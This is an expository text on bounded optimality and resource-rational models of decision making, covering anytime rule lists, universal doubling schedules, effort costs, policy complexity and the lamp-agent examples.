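Adding the 7-second rule to the end of either program worth 0.25 changes nothing, because it would finish only after the last possible deadline. Running the 5-second rule alone is worth the same as running the 2-second rule before it. The extra rule gains 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, which has probability 0.3, and loses 0.3 if it falls between 5 and 7 seconds, which has probability 0.2, so the expected gain and loss are both 0.06. If early deadlines were slightly more common, the longer program would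 be strictly better. With the given probabilities, the two programs are equally good by the standard of bounded optimality, although they behave differently. The 5-second rule alone gives no answer in half of all episodes, compared with a fifth for the longer program.

These values for an uncertain deadline assume that the machine gets a signal when the deadline arrives and can immediately give its best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian call such a signal a *herald*. Without one, an agent that keeps thinking risks missing the deadline. They don't analyze that case, but it breaks the tie in the example. If a machine has no herald and acts only when its list is finished, the 5-second rule alone is still worth 0.25, while the two rules together finish at 7 seconds and are worth $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$.

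### Finding the best list in advance

With three rules, one can check every program by hand. With 40 rules there are far too many orders to check, but Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one optimal list has its rules in increasing order of both quality and run time. The designer then only has to choose which rules to include. That leaves $2^{40}$ lists, about a trillion.

Their third theorem reduces this further by building up the best list one rule at a time. For each rule and each possible finishing time, the method records the most valuable list that ends with that rule at that time. Adding a rule with quality $q_i$ after one with quality $q_k$ increases the list's value by $(q_i - q_k)$ times the probability that the new rule finishes before the deadline. The number of steps grows with $n^2 L$, where $n$ is the number of rules and $L$ is their total run time. For 40 rules with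 run times of 1 to 40 units, $n^2 L$ is about 1.3 million. The designer does this calculation before the machine starts work, so it takes none of the machine's time.

The designer must know the rules' qualities and run times and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian also consider the case where the rules and their estimated qualities come from a learning procedure. If each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with the same run time, and each estimated quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the true one, the program falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen list and underrate a better one. For example, if the rules are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates are within 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04.

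### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter's arrival sets the deadline and signals that it has been reached. A letter in the right bin is worth 1 and a letter in the wrong bin 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time.

They gave the machine 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40, and assumed that a network running for time $t$ reads $1 - e^{-0.9t}$ of the codes correctly. A network therefore reads 59 percent correctly in one second and 99 percent in five. They compared four policies: the optimal sequence of networks, the best single network, the network that finishes before the next letter in 50 percent of cases, and the network that does so in 90 percent. The three single-network policies could use the reject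 option if the network ran out of time.

The sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when letters arrived about every ten seconds. At that rate the sequence did about 7 percent better on the same hardware. When letters came slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them. If a longer network ran out of time, a shorter one had usually produced an answer already. The 90 percent network did badly when letters came every three seconds or faster, but caught up with the best single network at slower rates. The 50 percent network did well only when letters came about every two seconds or faster.

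Russell and Subramanian also varied how regular the intervals were while keeping their average at 20 seconds. The sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew as the intervals became less regular. They conclude that a limited agent in an unpredictable environment benefits from having several default behaviors of increasing sophistication.

The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve and was not tested on a physical sorter. The real machine that inspired the example used a single network on a chip. Still, under the assumptions, the sequence cannot do worse than the best single network, because the method also considers programs with only one network.

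The sorter runs the same sequence for every letter, however clear the handwriting. A program could instead look at each letter and decide how long to spend on it. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained programs to choose how long to compute in real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. Their agent has a slow planner, which simulates many possible continuations of the game, and a fast network, which picks a reflex action in about two milliseconds. A small additional network, the gate, decides whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. The reflex network plays while the planner runs, and the planner accounts for the reflex moves so that its plan fits the state of the game when planning ends.

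The gate did better than any fixed planning time in all three real-time games and in two board games played against the clock. In the real-time games, the planner averaged 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate chose, so the improvement came from the timing of the computation rather than the amount. Deciding how long to think also takes time, as critics of Good's type II rationality pointed out, but running the gate once takes far less time than planning. Muppidi and colleagues held the planner fixed and compared only ways of choosing its planning time, so they did not prove that their program is the best one for its machine.

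### Allowing a faster machine

Finding the exact bounded-optimal program is practical for lists of rules, but Russell and Subramanian expect it to be difficult for richer kinds of program. Which program is optimal can also change with small details of the hardware. They therefore propose a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. A program meets this standard if, on a machine $k$ times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine.

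In the three-rule example with a uniform deadline, the 7-second rule alone is worth 0.21, so it is not bounded-optimal. On a machine 9 percent faster, it would finish in about 6.4 seconds and be worth just over 0.25, which matches the best program on the original machine. The 7-second rule is therefore asymptotically bounded-optimal, with $k = 1.09$. The 2-second rule's answer is worth at most 0.2 however fast the machine is, so that rule alone is not asymptotically bounded-optimal.

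This is the version of the definition that averages over environments. The main version covers tasks of every size $n$ and looks at the worst case for each size. If $V^*(l, M, n)$ is the lowest value that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of size $n$, then $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

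for every rival program $l'$ and every $n$ above $n_0$. Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ speeded up by a factor of $k$. (A parallel definition gives it $k$ times as much memory.)

This version rules out some slow programs because the same $k$ must work for all sizes. Suppose one program sorts $n$ items in $n^2$ steps and another in $n \log_2 n$. To keep up, the slower program needs a machine about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million, so no fixed $k$ is enough. Russell and Subramanian prove that when a task only requires a correct answer, and a quicker answer is always worth more, the asymptotically bounded-optimal programs are exactly those that computer scientists already call optimal.

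In ordinary complexity theory, speeding up the machine is equivalent to allowing the program more time. The two differ here because a program may choose how long to run and give up some quality for speed. Letting it run longer would change the problem it is solving.

### One program for every deadline

The best list of rules depends on the deadline, which the designer may not know. Russell and Subramanian show that a single program can be asymptotically bounded-optimal for a family of time pressures, provided these affect only the value of acting sooner or later and not the ranking of actions. They call such a program *universal*. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 time unit, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. The doubling construction comes from *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991).

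With a time unit of one second, none of the three rules meets a deadline of 1 second. The 2-second rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second rule is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule, taking 11 seconds in total. On the original machine, with a deadline uniform over 0 to 10 seconds, its value is 0.16, while the optimal value is 0.25. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, and its value rises to 0.55. At every moment, its current answer is at least as good as the best that any program could have ready on the original machine.

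A factor of four is enough whatever the rules are. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) explains this using *contract algorithms*, which must be given their running time in advance. If successive runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, the worst time to interrupt is just before a run finishes. Just before 15 units, the run of 8 is almost done, but the longest completed run is 4. Just before 31 units, the longest completed run is 8. The elapsed time is 3.75 times the longest completed run in the first case and 3.875 times in the second, and this ratio approaches 4 without reaching it as the doubling continues. So at any time $t$, a machine four times faster has completed a run that would have lasted at least $t$ on the original machine.

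In the three-rule example, a machine 2.2 times faster would already match every rival at every deadline, but no other schedule can guarantee a factor below 4 in general on a single processor. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved this. Bernstein and colleagues found the best possible factor for $m$ processors working in parallel:

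$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

The factor is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and about 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of processors grows. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the factor as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions.

*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that the guarantee cannot cover interruptions at arbitrarily early times, because every schedule needs some time to finish its first run. Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by making the time unit shorter than any rule's run time, so that no competing program has an answer that early either. If the programs for the individual deadlines are only asymptotically optimal, the universal program needs a speed factor four times the largest of theirs.

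The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. For an uncertain deadline, a herald signal is enough. A constant time cost provides no such signal, and the right stopping point depends on the cost. The designer therefore has to supply an aspiration level, and the program acts when an answer reaches it. This is a satisficing rule like Simon's, with a threshold calculated from the best program for that particular cost, so the universal program still needs some information about its environment.

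### How much the hardware still matters

Asymptotic bounded optimality ignores constant factors in a machine's speed or memory, but which rules meet the standard can still depend on the machine. Suppose the deadline is fixed at 3 seconds. On the original machine, only the 2-second rule finishes in time, so it is both bounded-optimal and asymptotically bounded-optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the 5-second rule finishes in 2.5 seconds and is worth 0.5. The 2-second rule can never match that, so it is no longer even asymptotically bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs will stay stable over a fairly wide range of speeds, as long as the machine is neither so small that slight changes alter the best design nor so powerful that it can compute perfect decisions in time.

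The speed factor also does not affect other bounds. A color-blind lamp agent remains color-blind on a faster processor, and a finger that slips one time in five still slips that often.

The weaker standard is most useful to engineers, who can often buy a faster machine or expect one to become available. It may be reasonable for them to use a universal program that needs four times the speed if this saves them from redesigning it for every deadline. But a psychologist cannot explain a goalkeeper's early dives with a program that would be excellent if her nerves were four times faster.

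## Judging disputed limits: effort, information capacity and knowledge

Psychologists sometimes explain behavior by the effort of thinking, a cap on how much information a person can use, or not having learned something. These limits are harder to classify than noise, memory or speed, but the same test applies. A limit belongs to the machine if removing it would let the machine produce new policies. If removing it would only change how the policies rank, it belongs in the utility function or the environment.

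### Effort as a price

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, begin with a definition close to Russell and Subramanian's. The best mind for a brain $B$ in an environment $E$ is

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}_B} \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(l_T) \mid E, m\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_B$ is the set of biologically feasible minds, $l_T$ is the agent's whole life history up to an unknown time of death $T$, and $u$ is the utility of that life. All the limits are in $\mathcal{M}_B$. The brain has a limited set of elementary operations (such as counting and recalling, but not applying Bayes' theorem), each operation takes time, and working memory may be small. These limits are bounds by the test above.

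Working out the best mind for an entire life is impractical, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic for one decision:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_B} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\,[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}\,[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \Big\}$$

$\mathcal{H}_B$ contains the heuristics the brain can execute. The cost of a heuristic depends on how long it runs ($t_h$), which mental resources it uses ($\rho$), and what those resources would be worth elsewhere per unit of time ($\lambda$). The model still excludes heuristics the brain cannot execute, but it does not exclude any because of their cost.

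The lamp agent whose sensor errs 20 percent of the time is right 80 percent of the time after one reading and 89.6 percent after three. Suppose a correct press earns one point and each reading subtracts 0.03 points for effort. Three readings are then worth 0.806 points on average and one reading 0.77, so the agent should take three. If each reading subtracts 0.05 points, three are worth 0.746 and one is worth 0.75, so the agent should take one. The larger deduction changes which program is best but removes no policies. Doubling the reward for a correct press makes three readings best again, even with the larger deduction. But no increase in the reward can restore a policy that sensor noise has removed.

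### Which costs are bounds in disguise

Lieder and Griffiths note that gathering information can require a person to spend money, lose time, make an effort to concentrate, or override an automatic response. They use the same equation for all these demands, but the demands differ under the test. A payment is an event in the world, so an ordinary utility function can already count it.

The penalty for lost time comes from a bound, the machine's limited speed. A session might last 12 moments, with each reading taking one moment and a new lamp appearing as soon as the agent presses. With one reading per lamp, the agent answers 12 lamps and gets 9.6 right on average. With three, it answers only four lamps and gets 3.6 right. One reading is better even with no penalty for effort, because the machine is slow. In the second equation, the value of a moment is 0.8 points, so two extra readings use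 time worth 1.6 points and gain less than 0.1. If a new lamp appears only every three moments, the extra readings don't reduce the number of lamps answered, and the value of a moment falls to zero. The theorist can therefore calculate this value from the machine's speed and the environment. A model of the whole session already accounts for lost time, so adding a separate penalty would count the same moments twice.

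Lewis and Howes similarly argued in a commentary on the article that constraints on the machine already capture trade-offs between time and accuracy. They conceded, however, that a penalty on internal states can draw distinctions that the older definition cannot. That definition, from Lewis and colleagues, assigns utility to histories and not to mechanisms, so two programs that produce the same policy always have the same expected utility. If two lamp programs press the same buttons but one silently rehearses the last color at every moment, a penalty on rehearsal is needed to rank the other one higher.

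Lieder and Griffiths derive their second equation from their first, which includes no penalty for effort. In reply to Lewis and Howes, they argued that the state a decision leaves behind, including the agent's beliefs, matters because it affects later decisions. This argument works for time and any other resource that a later decision could have used, but not for effort that is merely unpleasant, because such effort would count even in a person's last decision.

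A theorist can fit unpleasant effort into the older definition by treating the strain as something the agent observes. The strain then becomes part of the agent's history, and the utility function can penalise it. Lewis and colleagues allow subjective utility functions like this, with terms for novelty or risk. But this adds to the set of observations, and the strain still doesn't rule out any policies.

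Effort does reflect a bound, however, when it uses up a limited store. If the lamp agent's battery holds enough charge for 20 readings, no program can read 21 lamps. A larger battery makes more policies possible, so the battery is a bound, even if a theorist represents it, for convenience, as a penalty for each reading.

One finding can support explanations of both kinds. In experiments on quick perceptual choices, people might judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and earn more per minute by answering at the right speed. They gather more evidence before answering than the best strategy requires. Howes and colleagues report that Holmes and Cohen proposed two revisions to the model. The first assumes that people time their rewards imprecisely, which biases them toward slower decisions. The second assumes that finely adjusting the strategy takes more effort than the gain is worth.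 An imprecise internal clock is a bound, because a better clock would allow strategies that depend on more exact timing. The effort of adjustment is not a bound, because people could make the adjustment if the reward were large enough.

### The danger of freely chosen costs

A theorist who assumes a penalty without measuring it can make almost any behavior look optimal. When both colors are equally common, a lamp agent that always presses "red" is right only half the time. But if the theorist subtracts more than 0.30 points per reading, ignoring the lamp becomes the best program. The theorist can make any other program look best by penalizing the alternatives more.

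Theorists can also invent bounds to suit the data, but an invented bound is easier to detect than an invented effort cost. If a sensor has a 20 percent error rate and the colors are equally common, an agent can't identify them with 95 percent accuracy from a single reading. An agent that does so refutes the claimed error rate. An effort cost rules out nothing until the theorist fixes its size relative to the rewards. One safeguard is to estimate the cost in one task and use the same value in another.

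Lieder and Griffiths propose a cycle in which the researcher assumes which algorithms are available and what their costs are, derives the best algorithm, compares its predictions with people's behavior and revises the assumptions. They allow the researcher to stop even if people still deviate substantially from the predictions, provided that the model represents the constraints as accurately as the evidence reasonably permits. This prevents endless adjustment only if the evidence for the costs is independent of the behavior that the costs are meant to explain.

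### A ceiling on information

Another proposal limits how closely an agent's actions can depend on its situation, without saying what in the machine causes the limit. The measure is the *mutual information* between situation and action, which researchers in this field call *policy complexity*. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* defines it for a situation $s$, which occurs with probability $P(s)$, and an action $a$:

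$$I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action in that situation, and $P(a)$ is its overall probability across situations. Logarithms are to base 2, so the unit is the bit. An agent that ignores the lamp has a policy complexity of zero, because its press doesn't depend on the color. If both colors are equally common, always pressing the matching button takes one bit, and matching the color 80 percent of the time, the best the agent with the faulty sensor can do, takes 0.278 bits.

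If the faulty sensor is replaced with a rule that policy complexity may not exceed 0.278 bits, the best possible accuracy is again 0.80, but the rule allows policies that the sensor does not. Under one such policy, the agent never presses "green" when the lamp is red and presses it 45 percent of the time when the lamp is green. This policy has a complexity of about 0.273 bits, which is within the limit. An agent with the faulty sensor cannot follow it, because the sensor sometimes reads green when the lamp is red, so the agent could avoid pressing "green" at a red lamp only by never pressing it at all.

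The ceiling allows about 81 percent of the square of lamp policies, compared with 60 percent for the faulty sensor and 36 percent for the finger that slips one time in five. All three limits have the same maximum complexity and the same best accuracy when the colors are equally common. A capacity estimate of 0.278 bits is therefore not enough to identify the machine that produced it.

Raising the ceiling allows more policies, so the ceiling passes the test for a bound. But which policies it allows depends on how common each situation is. If the lamp is red 96 percent of the time, reporting its color perfectly takes only 0.242 bits, so an agent with a ceiling of 0.278 bits can do it. If the colors later become equally common, perfect reporting takes 1 bit, and the same agent can no longer do it. An agent with the faulty sensor can't report the color perfectly in either case.

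The theorist can make the ceiling a property of the machine alone by requiring every policy to stay below it for every mixture of red and green lamps. The policy of pressing "green" at 45 percent of green lamps and never at red ones then narrowly fails, because it requires 0.283 bits at the mixture where it needs the most information. Lowering the 45 percent to 44 brings it back under the ceiling. This version still allows policies that the sensor makes impossible, and it doesn't specify the mechanism.

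The ceiling on bits also does not count the memory and time a machine needs to approach it. Information theory's minimum bit counts are averages, and a machine generally approaches them by encoding many situations together, which takes both memory and time. A lamp agent that must answer each lamp before seeing the next may therefore be unable to produce every policy the ceiling allows.

### When the ceiling becomes a price

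*Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* describes the trade-off between reward and policy complexity as a curve showing the highest average reward possible at each level of complexity. An agent with a fixed capacity does best at the point where the curve meets that limit. Researchers often replace the limit with a weighted penalty on complexity. In *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a single parameter balances the policy's complexity against its performance, and varying this parameter traces the best available trade-offs.

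The two formulations can select the same policy, but only the ceiling is a bound. Suppose the colors are equally common, a correct press earns one point, and each bit of policy complexity subtracts half a point. The best policy is then right 80 percent of the time, as it is under the 0.278-bit ceiling. If the reward for a correct press doubles, the agent with the per-bit penalty should use more information, and its accuracy rises to 94 percent, while the agent with the ceiling stays at 80 percent.

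If $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for an action in a situation and $c$ is the price per bit, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto P(a) \times 2^{\,Q(s,a)/c}$$

The first factor favors actions that the agent takes often, even in situations where they earn less, and the second favors rewarding actions. Saving information therefore gives the agent something like a habit. When the colors are equally common and each bit of information used subtracts half a point, the agent presses "red" at 20 percent of green lamps. If the lamp is instead red 70 percent of the time, the agent presses "red" at 56 percent of green lamps and 83 percent of the time overall.

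The psychologist Samuel Gershman used this result to explain *perseveration*, the tendency to repeat earlier actions regardless of the reward they brought. He reanalysed two sets of data. In one, 91 people learned by trial and error which action earned a reward for each of three or six stimuli. In the other, 1,000 people played an online game in which they reported either which way leaves were moving or which way they pointed. The median player completed 2,735 trials.

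In both sets, people's rewards were close to the best possible for their policy complexity, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.96 between predicted and actual average rewards. Gershman also let the strength of the habit factor vary by raising $P(a)$ to a power. The theory predicts a power of 1, and the estimates fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89 percent of people in the first set and 96 percent in the second. A model with the power fixed at 1 explained the choices better than a model with the power fitted separately for each person.

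This is good evidence that habit varies with reward roughly as the formula predicts. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because Gershman calculated each person's policy complexity from the same choices that earned the rewards, and had no separate measurement of capacity. People also used more complex policies with six stimuli than with three. A fixed ceiling that already restricted them with three would have prevented this, so either the ceiling did not restrict them in the easier blocks, or they were adjusting their use of information as though weighing it against reward. People with the least complex policies also earned less than the theory predicted. Gershman suggested that they might have fewer resources for finding a good policy, or might be using rules that need little computation and don't solve this optimisation problem.

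More recent work extends the idea to other tasks and animals. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* examines how an agent with many possible actions can simplify its policy by considering only some of them. By the test, ignoring the other actions is part of the program if the agent could have considered them, and reflects a bound only if it could not. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* applies the framework to mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right. In some blocks of trials, the correct answer for one side earned twice as much water. Changing rewards in this way can in principle distinguish a fixed limit from one the animal would exceed for a larger reward, provided the overall stakes change and not just the balance between the two sides.

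Artificial learning agents can have the same restriction. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on both the psychological work and learning algorithms that include mutual information in their objective. Such an algorithm can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an action depends closely on the situation. The penalty changes what the agent learns to do, but the agent's network could still run a more complex policy. The agent is therefore capacity-limited only in its preferences, unless its hardware or network design also limits it.

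### Knowledge and past learning

Ignorance often fails the test for a limit, though it seems an obvious one. Suppose someone faces a safe whose six-digit code is 482913. Her brain could easily run the program "enter 482913", so the policy that opens the safe at once is already in her policy set, and telling her the code adds nothing to that set.

The theorist must therefore define the best program without accidentally giving her the code. If the *adaptation environment*, the environment for which the theorist selects the program, contains only this safe, the best program opens it on the first try. The theorist would then be crediting her with knowledge she has no way of having. The adaptation environment should instead include a million equally likely safes, one for each code. Any particular code then opens only one safe in a million, so the best program may be to look for a note under the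 keyboard.

Lieder and Griffiths treat limited knowledge in this way in a third equation. If $i$ is everything that experience and evolution have provided about the environment, then

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_B} \mathbb{E}_{E \mid i}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\,[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}\,[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \,\Big]$$

The new outer average covers every environment possible given $i$, weighted by its probability. Lewis and colleagues already average over a distribution of environments when they select a program, so their definition can represent the same ignorance without a new kind of bound.

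Some writers use the word "bound" more loosely. In their editorial, Howes and colleagues list three sources of bounds: experience, information-processing mechanisms and subjective utility. As an example of a bound from experience, they cite Ulrike Hahn's explanation that people misjudge randomness because they have seen only small samples. At any given place in a series of fair coin tosses, three heads followed by a tail are as likely as four heads in a row. But in 20 tosses, the first pattern appears at least once about 75 percent of the time, and the second only about 48 percent. Someone who has seen only short sequences and remembers which patterns occurred could reasonably conclude that four heads are rarer.

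Watching a million tosses would change this person's judgment without enlarging the set of policies her brain can produce. Her limited experience is therefore part of her adaptation environment. If she had watched a million tosses but could remember only the last 20, her memory would be a bound. Limited experience and limited memory would lead to the same mistake after 20 tosses but to different behavior after a million.

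Prior knowledge is harder to classify in Lewis and colleagues' model of the reading task. Their simulated reader starts with beliefs about how common each word is, which they estimated from word counts in a large body of text. The simulated reader needs less evidence before moving on from a common word, so the model predicts shorter looks at common words, and people's eye movements showed this effect. Lewis and colleagues attribute these beliefs to adaptation to earlier reading and list them with the program in their summary of the model. But when they searched for the best program, they varied only the two confidence thresholds and held the word frequencies fixed.

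In that search, the word frequencies are part of the machine, because letting them vary would add policies to the search. When explaining people, it is better to treat the frequencies as part of the adaptation environment, since someone who had read different books would have different expectations. A theorist can fix the frequencies as a shortcut, but should not present them as a permanent limit on how people read.

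Whether a missing skill counts as a bound depends on the period under study. A goalkeeper who has never learned to interpret a kicker's run-up may be unable to learn it during tonight's match. If the program space contains only what she can start doing tonight, it excludes every program that uses the skill, and her lack of training is a bound. If the program space covers a season, she can learn the skill, so her lack of it is not a bound but a result of the program she currently runs.

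If the period is very short, any behavior can meet the standard. At any instant, the goalkeeper is running only one program. If the theorist counts everything the goalkeeper has learned as part of the machine, no other program is possible, so that one is automatically the best. A theorist who freely chooses what knowledge to include can therefore justify any behavior, just as one who freely chooses effort costs can. The theorist has to state which skills and habits could have been different before claiming that the agent makes the best use of them.

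| Disputed limit | Does removing it add policies? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant mental effort | No | Utility, extended to internal states |
| Time lost to other decisions | Removing the price does not; a faster machine does | The machine's speed |
| Energy store that can run out | Yes | Machine |
| Ceiling on mutual information | Yes, though which ones may depend on how common each situation is | Policy set, with the mechanism left open |
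| Price per bit of information | No | Utility |
| Unknown fact, such as a safe's code | No | Adaptation environment |
| Small sample of past experience | No | Adaptation environment |
| Skill the agent cannot acquire in the period studied | Yes | Machine, for that period |
| Skill the agent could acquire in that period | No | Program |

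## Choosing the best program and judging the agent by it

The machine, the utility function and the environments together determine which program is best. Lewis and colleagues express this in one equation, adapted from Russell and Subramanian:

$$\{P^*\} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim (\langle M,P\rangle,\,E)} [\,U(h)\,] \Big]$$

In the equation, $U(h)$ is the utility of one history. The inner average covers all the histories that machine $M$ can generate in environment $E$ when it runs program $P$. The outer average covers the environments for which the theorist selects the program, weighted by their probabilities $p(E)$. The best program is the one with the highest overall average. The braces allow for more than one program to tie for best.

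The theorist picks the program with the highest expected utility rather than the one that best matches human behavior, so the agent's observed behavior does not appear in the equation. Lewis and colleagues say that the approach's explanatory power depends entirely on choosing the program this way, because that program could turn out to behave quite differently from people.

### The lamp agent in two rooms

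Consider again the lamp agent that has no memory and a sensor that errs 20 percent of the time. It gets one point for each correct press. One room has a lamp that is red 90 percent of the time, and another has a lamp that is red half the time. The agent's four deterministic programs have these average scores:

| Program | Mostly red room | Even room | Either room, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
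| Always press "red" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Follow the sensor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Do the opposite of the sensor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always press "green" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The best program for the mostly red room always presses "red", as before. If someone then moves the agent to the even room, that program scores 0.50, although a different program on the same machine could score 0.80 there. The mostly red room is the adaptation environment, for which the theorist selected the program. The even room is the *evaluation environment*, where someone observes the agent and tries to explain what it does.

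The agent's machine allows it to follow its sensor, and its poor score in the even room comes from the difference between the two rooms. But a color-blind agent would also score 0.50 there, so an observer who sees the agent only in that room could easily mistake it for a color-blind one.

The last column of the table shows the effect of the outer average. If the agent is equally likely to be in either room, the best program follows the sensor, even though that is not the best program for the mostly red room. Always pressing "red" becomes better only if the chance of the mostly red room is above 75 percent. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) makes the same point about agents with many tasks: the best program for all the tasks together may not be the best for any one of them. Das suggests that this could explain some ways people depart from decision theory.

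With enough memory, the agent could do better still. The sensor reads red 74 percent of the time in the mostly red room and 50 percent of the time in the even room, so an agent that counts the red readings among 100 can identify the room about 99 times in 100. It could then use the right program, and its average over a long stay would approach 0.85. An agent without memory cannot do this, but that lowers its score only because it faces more than one possible environment.

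Lewis and colleagues use the Wason selection task to show how this can apply to people. Four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. To check the rule, people must turn over the A and the 2. In one study only 4 percent did so, while 46 percent chose the A and the 7. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had argued that people's habits of reasoning fit a world where the properties named in rules are rare, as diseases and symptoms are, and where the aim is to gain information.

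In Lewis and colleagues' version of this argument, turning over the A and the 7 has an expected utility of 36.4 if each property is present in 10 percent of cases, compared with 30.3 for the A and the 2. If each property is present in 60 percent of cases, turning over the A and the 2 has the higher expected utility, 86.3 compared with 46.3. If the utility function rewards only a correct check of the rule, turning over the A and the 7 is better in both environments. The explanation therefore needs both an environment and a goal that differ from the experimenter's. It accounts for the most common answer, but it predicts that everyone will give that answer, and 33 percent of people turned over only the A. Lewis and colleagues also acknowledge that a different set of environments, or a limit on the machine, might have fitted equally well.

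### Why programs and not actions or deliberations

Good's type II rationality is a standard for the deliberation that leads to each action, which places it between perfect rationality, a standard for actions, and bounded optimality, a standard for programs. Russell and Subramanian explain one way to apply it to chess. One part of the machine examines positions that could arise from the current one, and a second part, the *metalevel*, decides which positions to examine. With a time limit on each move, the agent is type II rational if no other sequence of examinations within the limit would have led to a better move.

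The metalevel's task can be harder than choosing the move. With 30 positions to choose from at each step and time for ten steps, there are about $6 \times 10^{14}$ possible sequences. In general, the only way to find out what a sequence will reveal is to run it. Good proposed a simple metalevel procedure for chess that was nearly practical, but Russell and Subramanian consider it far from optimal.

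Das describes the resulting regress using the notation of the economist John Conlisk. If $P$ is the original problem, $F(P)$ is the problem of solving $P$ when deliberation has a cost. Solving $F(P)$ also takes deliberation, so the agent should instead solve $F(F(P))$, then $F(F(F(P)))$, and so on. According to Das, researchers who include deliberation costs almost always stop at $F(P)$ and assume that stopping there is good enough.

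The lamp agent that had to press the button for the current color shows how much even one extra level of reasoning can reduce accuracy. The lamp changed color with probability 0.1 per moment, and the agent was right 74 percent of the time with a quick program and 75.6 percent with a slower one. Suppose that after each reading, the agent spends one moment working out which program to run. It correctly chooses the slower one, but the reading is three moments old by the time it acts, so it is right only 70.5 percent of the time, less often than if it had run either program without thinking about the choice. If it also spends a moment deciding whether to make the comparison, its accuracy falls to 66.4 percent.

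A designer can avoid this loss by comparing the programs beforehand and installing the slower one. Bounded optimality still allows a program to choose how to compute, as the gate in Muppidi and colleagues' game-playing agent does. But the theorist compares whole programs, including the time they spend on such choices, so there is no need for a further level of reasoning about those choices.

Russell and Subramanian note that type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide if the designer builds the agent for one decision in one situation. In that case the best program may be a stored answer, such as the code that opens a particular safe. The two standards differ when the same program has to generate the deliberation for a wide range of situations.

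Computing can also change the world directly. Suppose a computer inside a small greenhouse controls a vent, which should be open when the air is above 30 degrees. The air is at 29.9 degrees, so the vent should be closed. A careful calculation takes ten seconds and the computer's heat warms the air by 0.2 degrees, so by the time the calculation is finished the vent should be open. The theorist therefore can't list the best action for each temperature first and then look for a program that produces it, because the best action depends on how much computing the program does. (In Russell and Subramanian's definitions only actions affect the environment, so the theorist would have to count the heat as an action.)

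Under this approach, an action is right or wrong only as part of a program. The lamp agent in the mostly red room presses "red" even when the lamp is green. It loses points on those presses, but no program available to the machine does better on average. Russell and Subramanian compare this with the move in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general rules, although philosophers made that move for other reasons. They also cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

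### The cost of finding a program and the cost of running it

Lewis and colleagues distinguish the computation needed to run a program from the computation needed to find it. The agent runs its program, which uses its time and memory at every step, but the work of finding the program falls to whoever or whatever selected it. When a theorist uses a week of computer time to solve the optimality equation for a model of a goalkeeper, the model doesn't assume that the goalkeeper does any of that computation.

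Finding a program that works can take far more computation than running it. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) studies agents that respond only to the current state of their environment. Such an agent's program is a table with one action for each state, so running it takes almost no computation. One of the paper's proofs amounts to sending the agent through a row of rooms, where it sets a lever in each to "true" or "false". At the end, a door opens if the settings satisfy a certain logical formula. With 100 rooms there are $2^{100}$ possible tables, about $10^{30}$. Once someone has found a table that works, the agent only has to look up one entry in each room.

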